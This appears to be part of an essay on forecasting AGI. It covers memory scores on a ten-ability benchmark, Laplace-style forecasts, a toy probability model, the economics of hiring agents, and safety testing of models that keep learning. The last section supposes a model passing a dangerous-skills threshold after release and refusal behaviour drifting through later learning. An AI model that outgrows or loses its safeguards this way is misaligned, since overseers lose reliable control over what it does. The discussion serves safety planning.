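Gradual technical progress can also have sudden economic effects. Suppose a firm lets agents work alone only once they perform 90% as well as an employee. If agents start at 70% and improve by five points a year, the firm will deploy none on their own for four years and may then deploy many at once. Someone who tracked only deployment would see a sudden jump and miss the steady rise in test scores.

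### How memory scored zero

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, general knowledge and visual processing, taken from a standard classification of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

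That part of the test gives 4 points for learned associations (such as a person's face and name, or a user's preferences), 3 for the gist of stories, films and past events, and 3 for exact recall. In a typical task, the tester teaches the AI a named cipher and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, asks it to encrypt a message. The tester must ask in a new session, with external tools such as internet search switched off.

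A product can still store information even if its underlying model scores zero under these rules. An agent with a notes file, for example, can keep a phone number indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long contexts and document retrieval to make up for missing memory "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Excluding such aids makes sense for testing a model by itself, but it is too strict for predicting what an employer can do with a complete product.

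The total score can mislead in the opposite direction. A system that was perfect at everything except memory storage would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions the equal weights, under which a system that retains nothing would lose only 10 points, about as many as the 9 it could earn for thinking quickly.

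*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much a model's score depends on the method of averaging. GPT-5's four scores for working memory were 100, 0, 25 and 50, which give an ordinary average of 43.8. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is only 1.9, and it would be exactly zero without a small correction. Combining all ten abilities this way would keep a model's overall score near zero until its memory worked, and then the score would rise sharply, though the same improvements could look steady in an ordinary average.

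The scores are also out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it is unclear whether 2026 models would score zero.

### Forecasting without a trend

The blog essay *Continual Learning* argues that forecasters can't extrapolate progress on an ability stuck at zero the way they can for language or reasoning. If AGI requires that ability, the essay concludes, any confident date for AGI is an illusion.

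A score near zero is weak evidence of how soon an ability will arrive. In ARC Prize's first tests on ARC-AGI-3, leading models scored 0.5% or less. Astra passed 60% within six months, though anyone extrapolating from the first scores would have predicted continued failure.

Some zeros also result from how a test awards points. In one memory task, the AI sees 10 to 20 words and must later name at least 90% of them. If one model remembers 10% and its successor 80%, both fail, so the improvement doesn't show. Measures with finer steps can detect such changes. Learning scores on Earthborne Rangers rose between July and October, although two dates are not enough to establish a trend.

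Forecasters can also use the time a problem has gone unsolved. Laplace's rule of succession says that after n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989. Counting the 37 years from 1990 to 2026 as failures gives a 4/42, or about 10%, chance of a solution by the end of 2030. Starting after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 leaves only six failures and gives a 4/11, or about 36%, chance. The later start seems more reasonable because laboratories now spend far more on the problem, but the rule doesn't determine which start to use.

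So a forecast is possible without a trend, but it depends heavily on judgement. *Continual Learning* is right to distrust anyone who is nearly certain of a date. But it goes too far in calling prediction impossible, since even this crude method gives some reason to doubt a chance of either 1% or 99% by 2030.

### A forecast with three inputs

A toy calculation shows how the main disagreements affect a forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance (g) that AI's other abilities will be good enough for AGI by the end of 2030, a 40% chance (c) that developers will have solved continual learning by then, and a 50% chance (n) that AGI requires it. These numbers are only for illustration. The gap prevents AGI if continual learning is both necessary and unsolved, so if the three are independent,

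P = g × [1 − n × (1 − c)] = 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 42%

| Change to one input | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Other abilities: 80% instead of 60% | 56% |
| Continual learning solved: 80% instead of 40% | 54% |
| Continual learning solved: 0% | 30% |
| Continual learning certainly needed | 24% |
| Continual learning certainly not needed | 60% |

Patel's argument raises n, Amodei's raises c, and the argument that AI can do without continual learning lowers n. The effect of changing either number depends on the other. With n at 50%, raising c from 40% to 80% adds 12 points to the forecast. With n at 100%, meaning AGI certainly needs continual learning, the same change adds 24 points, doubling the forecast from 24% to 48%. Amodei's optimism therefore matters most if Patel is right that the ability is essential.

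The inputs are probably not independent. If Kokotajlo is right, AI that is good enough in other ways will help solve continual learning. Suppose the chance of a solution is 60% if the other abilities suffice and 10% if they don't, which still averages 40%. The forecast then rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 48%. But if AGI needs continual learning because no system of notes can replace it, the problem is probably harder. Suppose the chance of a solution is 20% if AGI needs it and 60% if not, which again averages 40%. The forecast then drops to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 36%.

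The same three inputs can give any answer from 10% to 60%, depending on how they are related. Two people could agree on every input and still disagree widely about AGI because they have different ideas of how one development affects another.

### What the forecasts are about

Published dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events:

| Forecast | Event | Date | Does it require learning on the job? |
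|---|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds for 2028 | Not necessarily |
| Patel, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | Even odds for 2032 | Yes |
| Khoja, October 2025 | A released model scores above 95% on the ten-ability test | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 | It requires long-term memory |
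| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | Only as far as coding needs it |

Khoja's forecast is more optimistic about memory than it may appear. Even a model with full marks for the other nine abilities has only 90 points, so it needs more than 5 of the 10 points for memory storage to score above 95. Khoja must therefore think it at least 50% likely that a model will earn more than half of those points by the end of 2028, in new sessions and without external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their scores don't directly predict automation or economic use.

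Kokotajlo's forecast comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company reaches the Automated Coder milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Three months earlier, his median had been late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. According to the update, one reason for the change was a switch to METR's newer time-horizon data.

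Those data don't measure learning from one task to the next, because agents start each of METR's tasks without knowing the project. They do reflect some learning within a task, since an agent can't finish a long one without keeping track of what it has found. The AI Futures model goes from automated coding to automated research judgement and then to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It has no separate stage for learning on the job, so such learning can affect the forecast only through these stages.

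That may be reasonable for coding, where comments, tests and the history of past changes record much of what an engineer needs to know. Patel's video editor has to learn what the audience likes, and little of that is written down. Automated coding could therefore arrive years before AI that can learn any office job. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster expects automated coding somewhat earlier than Lifland does, and AI that outperforms top experts in general somewhat later.

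Some definitions of AGI leave out learning on the job. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) that Astra met the definition Forrester had published 13 months earlier. It also acknowledged that today's models don't adapt to a user's preferences over months. AGI may still be years away by Patel's definition, even though Patel and Forrester could agree on everything Astra can do.

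### What rising scores leave out

Most benchmarks test each new model without experience of the task. A rapid rise in scores is therefore good evidence of how well next year's model will do on its first day at a task, but weak evidence of how well it will do after a hundred days of working on it.

The overhang essay suggests that continual learning could speed up the growth of time horizons, as reinforcement learning may have done when their doubling time dropped from about seven months to four or five. Going from a time horizon of 16 hours to one of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings, or between 13 and 14 months at four months each. If better learning cut the doubling time to three months, it would take about ten months, so the date on the chart would move forward by only a few months. Continual learning could matter much more in an office, where the agent would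 keep its experience from one task to the next.

### When does an agent that can't learn get hired?

In his December essay, Patel attributes the slow adoption of AI to missing abilities. He calls it an excuse when companies say, as they often do, that any new technology takes time to spread. Skilled immigrants find work quickly, and an AI that could do their jobs would be easier to hire, because it could read a firm's messages in minutes and a copy of a proven model would carry less risk than an unknown applicant. Yet knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars each year, thousands of times AI companies' revenue at the time.

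He is probably right that missing abilities explain much of this difference, but they don't explain all of it. To use an agent, even a very capable one, a firm would have to rebuild its security rules and decide who is liable for the agent's mistakes, which it doesn't have to do when it hires a person.

Whether an agent needs to learn also depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose a new employee produces 40 units of work in the first month, and her monthly output rises by 10 until it reaches 100. An agent produces 70 every month and never improves. After seven months, each has produced 490 units, and from then on the employee is ahead. If both cost the same, the firm should use the agent for a three-month project and hire the person for a permanent job. A cheaper agent would remain the better choice for longer.

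If a new model every three months raises the agent's monthly output by 10 units, up to the same maximum of 100, the employee never catches up in total output. AI could take over long-term jobs in this way without learning anything itself. But a new model would lack local knowledge, such as which client always pays late. If such gaps kept the agent at 80 units a month, the employee would match its total output after nine months and then exceed it. Forecasts of economic use therefore depend on how much of a job requires general skill, which the developer can supply, and how much requires local knowledge.

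### Testing a system that will change

For a model that keeps learning, a single test score before release isn't enough to decide on safeguards. Suppose a company applies strict controls to any model that scores at least 60 on a test of dangerous skills. One model scores 50 and never changes. Another scores 40 but gains 3 points with each month of use. The second model looks safer on the day of the test, but it reaches 60 in less than seven months.

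Testers would therefore need to estimate how fast a model improves as well as how good it is at first. Before release, they could test it, give it realistic practice, and then test it again. Even that might underestimate its improvement if thousands of copies later shared what they had learned.

The overhang essay describes another problem with changes to the weights. A model trained to refuse requests that involve deception may stop refusing some of them if later learning changes what it treats as deception, even though nobody trained it to be less careful. The essay predicts that developers will rely more on monitoring systems while they are in use, limiting what the systems can change about themselves, and investigating incidents.

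If Patel is right that early systems will learn slowly and badly, testers will have years to find out which safeguards work. But if the gap closes suddenly, the first system that learns well could reach customers while its developer is still using tests designed for models that don't change.
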